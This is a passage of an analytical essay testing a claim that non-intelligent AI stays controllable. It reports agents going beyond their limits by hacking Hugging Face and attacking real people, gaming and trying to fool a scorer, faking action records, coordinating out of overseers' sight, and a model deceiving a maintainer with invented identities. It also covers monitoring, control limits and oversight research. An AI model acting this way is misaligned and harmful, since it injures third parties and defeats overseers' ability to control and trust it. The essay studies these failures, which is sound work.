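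Results on ordinary office work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original tasks. Faisal writes that the investor Ramez Naam used published internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate the 80% time horizon for real work, which was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Projections from METR's chart were 33 to 41 times higher.

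These results should reassure anyone worried about machines that run whole companies well. They are less reassuring about control, because people can delegate tasks that a system does badly. Longer tasks also involve more unstated limits. If an hour's work involves five limits and a week's work involves 200, a system that respects each limit 99% of the time will get through the hour without breaking any 95% of the time, but through the week only 13% of the time.

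### Agents that start without a request

Personal agents extend delegation to tasks the user may not have requested. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune reported that a Dot can browse the web, send e-mail and make purchases on its own initiative, through the accounts its user has connected. Meta has a competing agent called Muse. According to CNA, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

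A Dot that acts on its own initiative is not strictly a tool, since a tool acts only when someone uses it. Its user sets some bounds by choosing which accounts to connect, but access to an e-mail account still allows it to do a great deal. If a landlord writes to ask whether a tenant will renew the lease, an agent with access to the tenant's e-mail could answer yes, trying to help. The tenant may have told only friends about a new job in another city, so the agent could not have known about it. The tenant could disconnect the account that afternoon, but the landlord would already have the reply.

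Such agents appeal to people because they don't have to think of everything in advance, so requiring a complete list of limits would defeat the purpose. Having the agent ask for confirmation before it buys anything or sends a message would restore much of the user's control, but it would also cause the interruptions that people wanted the agent to spare them.

### Whether open-ended work takes intelligence

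A defender of the controllability claim can reply that it does not cover any of these systems, because it concerns only systems with high skill and low learning efficiency. An open-ended task will eventually produce a situation that nobody prepared for, and a system that copes must have worked out something new. Such a system is intelligent in Chollet's sense, so its escape from control would not refute a claim about non-intelligent systems.

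Some evidence fits this reply. Chollet told Patel that people need intelligence as soon as they face change or uncertainty, and raising sales involves both. GPT-6 Astra, which can finish week-long tasks, also learns unfamiliar games efficiently. Models have been weakest on METR's judgement tasks, where stored methods probably help least.

But long tasks do not seem to require much learning efficiency. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks but scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. A defender of the claim can point out that METR had specified the software tasks carefully, and that the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup may have understated what the model could learn. Still, the model could complete many steps of skilled work without supervision even though it could barely begin an unfamiliar game.

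The reply also confuses being given an open-ended task with doing it well. The furniture firm could give the task "raise sales this quarter" to a system that learns poorly but has a large stock of sales techniques. The system might write excellent e-mails, send them to 50,000 people who had opted out, and offer discounts that the firm couldn't afford. The claim covers this system because it has high skill and low learning efficiency, but the firm isn't directing what it does.

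Noticing a limit may take more intelligence than achieving the result. Stored knowledge is enough to avoid an ordinary vase. Recognising that this vase is sacred, or that the medical supplies matter more today, means working out the purpose of a rule in a case it was not written for. A skilled system that learns poorly could therefore be good at reaching its target but bad at recognising what it should not do along the way. This is a problem mainly for the strong version of the claim, since a firm can still disconnect such a system from e-mail.

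Excluding systems that succeed at open-ended work makes the claim easier to defend but much less useful. It would still cover route planners, bottle sorters and perhaps translation services, but these systems can do so few things that their operators already have good reasons to expect control. The exclusion would leave out the strongest general agents, which companies are connecting to mailboxes and bank accounts.

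The claim's exclusion of intelligent systems also needs a test that people can apply beforehand. Someone deciding whether to give a Dot access to a bank account would have to know first whether it counts as intelligent. If a defender calls a system intelligent only after people have lost control of it, no event could count against the claim. ARC-AGI-3 might serve as the test, provided that the score is for the whole system and not just the model.

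## Two incidents of July 2026 as tests of the claim

During two cybersecurity tests in July 2026, AI agents attacked real targets, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI ran one test and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the other. In both, the testers gave agents a goal, let them choose the steps, and turned off safeguards that normally block hacking.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

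OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a named security flaw in a program to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions allowed only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

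ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible because nobody could get in through the named flaw. OpenAI's technical report says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

The trouble started in May, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking for it in an online store that OpenAI's agents used for downloading software. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. In late June agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the store. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the test and the agents' improvised message board, but the staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages. The company also blocked the routes the agents had used, and it resumed the tests on 7 July.

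By the next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas that other agents could see. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

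Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

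The agents divided this work into projects, such as swapping the target programs for easier ones and faking the records of their actions. Scoring began only after an agent had finished, so no agent could watch it. Some agents left behind small programs that would report to the message board when the scorer ran, and one of these programs revealed part of the command that started the scorer. Such experiments could ruin an agent's score. One agent wrote "Sacrifice rational" after hesitating over whether to end its run, with a lot of time left, to help the others.

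The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, grew out of this search for clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning agents found a way to read private data on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one server to having administrator access to several clusters of machines.

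Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July agents in later tests gained control of part of OpenAI's research computers, which set off an alert. While investigating the alert, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and realised on 20 July that OpenAI's own agents might have been the attackers.

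The two reports differ somewhat on what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most agents mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model sorted these reasons, and the researchers had little time to check its work.

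The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to e-mail a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The agent that proposed the e-mail accepted the veto. But in about 1,300 records, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

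### The attack on an open-source project

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test on two simulated computer networks, in which an agent has a task such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, which meant they did not have to break out of anything to reach the outside world. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

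Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages don't reliably indicate how often the models would do this elsewhere, partly because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

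In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which was "a mistaken target" according to an AISI diagram that Willison discusses. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

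The agent also sent files and messages to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding assistants to run harmful code. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the test. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

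At first AISI could not tell whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which it replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When AISI asked separately about the attack, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

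The attack is therefore hard to blame on a simple misunderstanding. The model might not have believed AISI, since a tester can call a fictional person real. But it could at least recognise the harm when asked, and that ability did not stop the attack. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising a test, so AISI cannot assume that all of it would carry over to ordinary use.

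A misunderstanding more plausibly explains four other incidents that Anthropic investigated. In those tests, an outside company told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the internet.

### How control failed

The same questions can be put to both events. "Large" and "small" in the table are judgements about how much each factor contributed.

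| Question | Hugging Face break-in | AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| What did the testers ask for? | Capture a flag through one named flaw, and no other way | Solve a simulated network, with no rule about outsiders |
| Which part of control failed first? | Specification: training had rewarded forbidden shortcuts | Prediction: AISI did not expect agents to go after real people |
| Speed | Large: one server to several clusters in under 13 hours | Small: the main attack took days and had to wait for a person's approval |
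| Number of copies | Large: about 700 attackers sharing discoveries | Small: mostly one agent, though others reused its accounts |
| Opacity | Small during the attack, because agents stated their plans in words | Large for one question: what the model took to be real |
| Open-ended instructions | Moderate: a fixed route, but days in which to try others | Large: internet access and few stated limits |
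| Learning or stored skill? | Both | Mostly stored skill, as far as anyone can tell |
| What remains unknown | Why the coordinators stopped, and whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | When the agent realised that its targets were real, and how likely such attacks are outside tests |

OpenAI's instructions were clearer than most and ruled out every method but one, so an unstated limit was not the problem. But OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the research model's training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward for doing so, which made similar behaviour more likely. As with the CoastRunners boat, the score rewarded something the developers didn't want. The warning that other methods would fail may have made matters worse by giving the agents a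 reason to hide their methods.

The failure that led most directly to the break-in was that OpenAI's correction did not last. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, but agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. OpenAI had closed particular routes, but the agents still tended to look for new ones.

OpenAI could also have stopped the tests in time. Its staff knew about the message board on 27 June, two weeks before agents first took private data from Hugging Face. They had the authority and information to end the tests but misjudged how serious the situation was. The decision took more than three weeks, from the first alert on 27 June to 20 July, compared with most of 45 minutes at Knight Capital.

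AISI took an hour to stop the agent once someone had noticed the problem, but by then the agent had been working for about three days. The institute was not watching the test live, and its general security monitoring detected the traffic only afterwards. The first failure was one of prediction, because AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

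The number of copies made the Hugging Face attack much harder to prevent. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. When one agent refused, the others carried on without it. Even if 99% of agents would have refused, 20,000 agents would still have included about 200 willing ones, which might have been enough for the attack to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues also think the agents together did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, however long it ran.

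Opacity played a smaller part than one might expect, because although nobody could read the agents' plans from their weights, the agents wrote many of those plans down. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running then.

However, the agents produced far too much text for people to read. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent's record often ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credit to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the records contained entries that the agents had faked. All the fakes they found were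 small experiments, though better fakes would have been harder to find, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they made them to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

### What the attacks required

The Hugging Face attack partly supports premise 4, that escaping control means coping with situations nobody prepared the system for. Some of the security flaws the agents used were previously unknown, so no one could have trained the agents on those exact flaws. The agents also designed experiments to learn about a scorer they had never seen.

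But much of what the agents did was closer to stored skill. The flaws were new, but the agents may have found them with familiar methods. The message board was not entirely their own idea, because OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board. The agents developed conventions for using it, such as personal mailboxes and digital signatures, but people invented both long ago.

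They also learned badly at times. They announced patterns in how often their machines restarted, made predictions from very little evidence, and were wrong. None of them discovered during those days that the check they feared did not exist.

The controllability claim would not cover the agents if they had been brilliant learners, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, scored far lower on ARC-AGI-3 than the models released that autumn, though better memory settings helped. It played a minor part in the attack, mostly by reproducing what other agents had found, but it ran commands on a Hugging Face server. A fairly poor learner can therefore do a great deal with a discovery that another system has made and written down.

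The research model did most of the attacking, and OpenAI has not published an ARC-AGI-3 score for it. A defender of the claim could reply that the model must have been an efficient learner to find new flaws. That may be true, but the attack itself is the only evidence for it.

The message board makes it harder still to judge each model separately, because the system as a whole learned more than any one copy did. Each agent worked with frozen weights and might have forgotten a discovery when its run ended, but other agents could read about it. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's store and used it to regain administrator access without repeating the earlier work.

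The AISI test gives less evidence that the agent had to learn anything new. Inventing fake reviewers and pressing a busy volunteer to accept bad code are well-known tricks that a model could have read about in training. When challenged, the agent adapted by hiding the evidence and changing names, but those tricks are familiar too. An agent that understood its situation better might not have chosen the wrong project. Without an ARC-AGI-3 score for Mythos 5, it is hard to say how good a learner it was.

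Both incidents count heavily against the strong version of the claim, that a system either follows its operators' directions or merely fails. The agents that got into Hugging Face's servers did neither. Anyone defending the claim has to argue that the systems learned too well for it to cover them, and this argument is weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The weak version of the claim holds up better. Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, and at least one agent that lost it decided to wait for the service to recover. OpenAI shut down the research model, and AISI ended its runs without resistance. But Wijk and colleagues found little reasoning about how to evade people, so the incident barely tested whether agents trying to resist a shutdown could succeed. The later attack on OpenAI's own computers is more worrying, because the agents gained administrator rights over some of the systems their operators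 relied on.

### Three explanations

Archer and Suhendra use the Hugging Face breach to support their view that AI systems cannot step back and question a plan. They argue that the breach showed "the boundaries of AI's generality" and was not a case of rogue AI.

This description fits much of what happened. Hundreds of agents spent days on a check that did not exist and attacked a company that had little to do with their task. When they decided a task was impossible, they usually looked for a way to cheat and rarely considered telling anyone. The AISI agent's long campaign against the wrong project also fits the description, although Archer and Suhendra were writing about other incidents.

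Archer and Suhendra's explanation accounts less well for the agents that hesitated. Several asked whether the attack was ethical, one refused to take part, and another stopped a colleague from e-mailing a stranger. Mythos 5 could also describe its attack as harmful. Archer and Suhendra could answer that a model is still only continuing a text when it produces a moral objection, and that an objection with no effect on conduct is a sign that reflection is missing. But the refusal and the intervention did affect what the agents did. If a moral refusal does not count as reflection, it is unclear what a machine could do that would count.

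Michael I. Jordan blamed the people running the tests. In the interview with Cerf, he said that OpenAI had been doing "rather stupid experiments" in which it let agents do anything and encouraged them. He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. He expected more such episodes and thought people would turn them into stories about self-aware machines bent on destroying humanity.

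Jordan called superintelligence a science-fiction term and said that talk of it became very harmful when it dominated public debate. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of human extinction, Jordan dismissed such resignations as a moralizing performance and AI companies' calls for regulation as theatre. He may be right about some people's motives, but those motives don't affect whether the agents were under control.

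His engineering explanation is strong because it accounts for the impossible tasks, the alert that staff did not act on, the faulty instructions at AISI and the lack of live monitoring. Willison took a similar view of the AISI test, writing that with the internet on and the filters off, it was "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets.

However, Jordan exaggerates when he says that OpenAI let the agents do whatever they wanted. OpenAI had restricted the method they could use, cut them off from the internet and tried to keep them apart. Its training rewards did encourage cheating, but by accident. Poor engineering also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 21% of its runs while five other models never did so under the same loose controls. The model itself must have made some difference, unless the later agents were mostly following the lead of the first.

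Jordan's explanation also supports the controllability claim less than its tone suggests. If agents stay under control only when engineers give them solvable tasks, watch them constantly and act on every alert, then the control comes from the engineers' care, not from the agents' lack of intelligence. A chemical plant likewise needs careful engineers, even though chemicals have no intelligence.

The evaluators and developers mostly describe the events as failures of both alignment and safeguards. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved, which made up only 22% of the test. It also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

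This explanation best accounts for the differences between models and setups. In OpenAI's early experiments, agents on ExploitGym became more than 100 times less likely to attack other systems when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often. Both results would be hard to explain if every capable model were bound to behave this way. The explanation also accounts for why telling Mythos 5 the truth about its target did not help, since the fault seems to lie in the model's tendencies rather than in a lack of information.

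OpenAI's claim that the combination was rare is harder to accept. Its agents had been using improvised message boards since May, in training as well as in tests. Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, agents in AISI's test were also leaving one another messages and sharing accounts, though that test had a different main model, a different operator and far fewer copies. Impossible or nearly impossible tasks are also common outside laboratories. For example, a manager may unknowingly set one by telling an agent to raise sales by 40% this quarter.

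## Keeping systems as tools through the rules of their use

If careful engineering keeps AI agents in check, as Michael I. Jordan suggested after the July attacks, then control depends on how people deploy a machine rather than on what the machine is like. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had built a theory on a similar idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argue that this requires neither drastic new policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count technologies with large effects as "normal", and compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades as factory owners worked out how to use it.

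### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate and that power is what matters for control. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate, which their ancestors could not do.

An AI system could be extremely capable and still have little power, if people gave it little access to anything. Likewise, a mediocre tax adviser who has the password to a client's bank account has more power over the client's money than a brilliant one who can only write the client letters.

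Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as happening in two steps. Greater capability first brings an AI system more power, and enough power then puts it beyond people's control. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, which means getting powerful systems to pursue the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step by keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

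They expect people to manage this partly because people will have AI too. They argue that it is fair to compare an AI system with people who use AI, not with unaided people. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Where a job requires superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge overall.

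They also think a system has to behave acceptably on small tasks before people give it more access. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them instead, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach nearly the same conclusion as the controllability claim, but from a very different premise. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they note that language models can already learn some tasks from a few examples. The ARC-AGI-3 scores, which make it doubtful that the controllability claim covers the best models, therefore don't weaken their argument. But their conclusion depends on people limiting what a system can access. If a firm gave all its passwords to a system that learns poorly, the controllability claim implies that the firm would still be in charge, whereas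 Narayanan and Kapoor would say that it had given up the limits that kept it in charge.

This approach assumes that people decide how much power a system gets, and that assumption is its weak point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on an AI system lie outside it, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. That is true of a budget or a locked door but less true of a login page, because a system that is good at breaking into computers can give itself permissions that nobody granted, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A system can therefore use its capabilities to gain power without anyone's consent. Those agents did so by hacking, much of which an agent can do with stored skill.

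### Revisions since the July attacks

The 2025 guide also said that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan and Kapoor became less confident after the summer of 2026. That September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they wrote that they had been too sure that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI abilities develop, and so how quickly agents could become good at hacking.

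They also admitted that they had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing models, as opposed to selling them. This third gap may be the most serious for their theory. The paperclip robot loses its owners' trust in an early trial, where it can do little damage, but OpenAI's agents did their damage in such a trial, before any customer had to decide whether to trust them.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they no longer regard control as a solved problem. They want more research on controlling capable agents, usable tools based on what researchers already know, and changes within companies so that staff use those tools. They expect extra money to do more good there than in alignment research. This moves them somewhat closer to their critics. For example, *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 post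 on the forum LessWrong, denies that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

They also find some comfort in the episode, because the agents' behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is a fair reading of the July episode, though the next group of agents may be better at hiding their actions.

By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called for a broad set of defences centred on resilience, which is a society's ability to absorb harm and keep working. This is a sensible aim, but resilience helps most when control has already failed. Narayanan had stated another limit in his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), saying that the framework would hold unless some discontinuity occurred, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

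### Ordinary limits at a veterinary practice

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly propose old methods from computer security and accident prevention. Suppose a veterinary practice uses an AI agent to book appointments, reorder supplies and answer pet owners' emails.

| Limit | At the practice | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can use the diary, the mailbox and three suppliers' websites, but not the bank account | It sends one owner's details to another |
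| Approval before irreversible steps | A receptionist confirms any message that cancels an operation | She confirms without reading |
| Spending and rate limits | £300 of orders and 100 e-mails a day | It orders the wrong vaccine, cheaply |
| Logs | A separate program records every action, and the agent cannot edit the record | Nobody looks until an owner complains |
| Someone who can stop the task | Any member of staff can suspend the agent with one click | It is Sunday |

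Like Drexler's limits on inputs and outputs, rules on how a system is used work even if nobody can interpret the model's internals. If an agent can spend at most £300 a day on supplies and a manager checks its orders every Monday, it can waste at most £2,100 (£300 × 7) before she notices. This holds however capable the agent is, as long as it can't change the limit.

Approval is harder to get right. If the agent takes 400 actions a day and a receptionist needs 30 seconds to judge each, checking everything would take her 3 hours and 20 minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a rule like that either to lead the person to approve actions without really checking them or to lose out to a less safe rival. If she checks only the actions that are hard to undo, and there are 20 of those, she needs ten minutes. The practice can reduce that number further by making more actions reversible, for instance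 by holding each e-mail in the outbox for 15 minutes.

Permissions can also be harmless individually but risky together. An agent can leak medical records by e-mail only if it can both read the records and send e-mail. Ten permissions form 45 pairs to consider, plus groups of three or more. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a model asked for a persuasive e-mail cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the harm lies in how the person combines it with other steps. They therefore put more trust in defences such as e-mail filters than in a model's refusals.

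They also mention more elaborate measures, such as having a simple and reliable AI system watch a more capable one, or letting an agent learn to pass a decision to a person when it is unsure. These measures depend more on how the models behave than a spending limit does, so they give less protection if the model itself is at fault.

### Failing instead of working around the rules

Microsoft wants to build one such limit into its own models. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for them. The draft, which THE Journal described that month, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

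Under that last rule, an agent facing one of the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test should have reported that it could not find a way in, and stopped. At the veterinary practice, an agent that had spent its £300 should tell the staff that the bandages will run out on Thursday, rather than split the order between two accounts.

The rule is awkward for the controllability claim because Microsoft treats the "merely failing" of premise 3 as something that developers have to train into a model. If a lack of intelligence were enough to produce this behavior, developers wouldn't need the rule.

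So far the code shows only what Microsoft wants. THE Journal reported that the company had not yet used the draft in training, and that a revised version was meant to guide development from 2027. Getting models to follow the code is the hard part, because a training score can reward a shortcut that the written rules forbid, as happened with OpenAI's research model. But written rules have some effect even without training, as Dreadnode found with its strict warnings.

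The rule also has a commercial cost. A model that follows it will report failure on some tasks that a less strict rival appears to finish, and a customer who sees only the results may prefer the rival.

### People who watch reliable machines

Most of these limits depend on a person to read a log, approve a step or stop a task. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) discusses a distinction between oversight, which means monitoring what others do, and control, which also requires being able to act directly. A receptionist with a stop button, for example, may still monitor the system poorly.

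In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate. The main ones are watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display that rarely changes. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. And if a plant uses a computer because it decides better or faster than people, people cannot check its decisions in real time.

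Taking over is difficult because skill fades without practice. An operator who has only watched for a year will be slow and clumsy at the controls, but will have to use them when the plant is behaving abnormally and running it takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator.

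Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* makes similar objections to human supervision of autonomous systems. People get bored, and no single person can understand every part of a large system, let alone intervene usefully.

Recent experiments on AI output mostly support Bainbridge. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which the doctors were free to ignore. All the doctors had taken a course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors, chosen at random. Despite their training, those doctors scored 73.3% on average for their diagnoses, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received sound advice.

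Requiring people to correct an AI system's errors can make them accept more of those errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. Attitudes mattered more than age or education, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An operator could therefore hire sceptical people as supervisors, though the system's most enthusiastic users are probably more likely to be chosen.

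There is also some evidence that skills fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before they began using AI to 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised experiment, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

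People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills it requires. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to supervise an AI programmer.

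None of these studies followed someone who watched an agent for months. The doctors in Pakistan saw errors in half their cases, whereas a good agent may make one in a thousand, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that rare errors are harder to catch. If so, a more skilled machine makes the person overseeing it less able to control it, even if the machine learns poorly. Better design can help. For example, the veterinary practice could run its diary by hand one morning a week so that somebody still knows how, and add a few deliberate mistakes to the agent's work to see whether anyone notices.

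### Who pays and who was in control

After the attack on Hugging Face, American officials tried to hold OpenAI responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026 that California's law on advanced AI did not require the company to report what its agents had done. In August, 15 states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI and contended that its model had operated without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. California sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

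California is arguing that OpenAI could have kept control of its agents and failed to, so a win for the state would not show that OpenAI controlled them. A court could accept that nobody at the company knew about the attack while it was happening and still find the company responsible, on the grounds that a careful company would have known.

The law sometimes holds people liable for harm even if they were not careless, as with the owner of a tiger. If a bakery's van driver hits a parked car on a delivery, the bakery usually has to pay, although nobody at the bakery was driving. Courts do this partly because the bakery profits from the deliveries and is better placed than the car's owner to prevent accidents or insure against them.

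The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. In December 2026 Transformer described it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Liability for unintended actions makes sense only if models sometimes do things their developers did not direct, which contradicts the strong version of the controllability claim.

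Liability can still lead to more control later. Suppose a company's agent has a 2% chance each year of doing $5 million of damage to strangers, and a safeguard costing $40,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.5%.

- Expected damage avoided: (2% − 0.5%) × $5,000,000 = $75,000 a year
- Cost of the safeguard: $40,000 a year

The safeguard is worth buying, but the company gains from it only if it has to pay for the damage. If the strangers bear the loss, the company saves $40,000 by going without the safeguard. Kapoor and Narayanan favour holding AI companies liable, and want lawmakers to make that liability clear. Liability is a weaker incentive when the possible damage exceeds the company's assets, since the company cannot pay more than it owns.

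Who pays also matters. The SAFE AI Act would put the cost on developers, but at the veterinary practice the staff set the permissions and the spending limit. A developer that has to pay for its customers' loose settings may fix stricter ones that customers cannot change. This would probably improve control overall, but it would leave less control to the operator, whose control the claim is about.

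Blame can also fall on someone with hardly any control. The practice might name its receptionist as the person responsible for the agent's messages, although she has only ten minutes a day to check them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

### Competition and loose limits

Anyone who relies on limits has to explain why companies would keep them. Limits slow work down, and Branwen argues that people want results, which suggests that customers will choose the systems that interrupt them least. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

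Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously, had the best safety record of the four companies they compare, and also led the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it too early to say what the consequences of its approach would be. They believe that safety contributed to success. However, four companies are a small sample, and regulators revoked Cruise's licence, so market forces were not the only cause of these outcomes.

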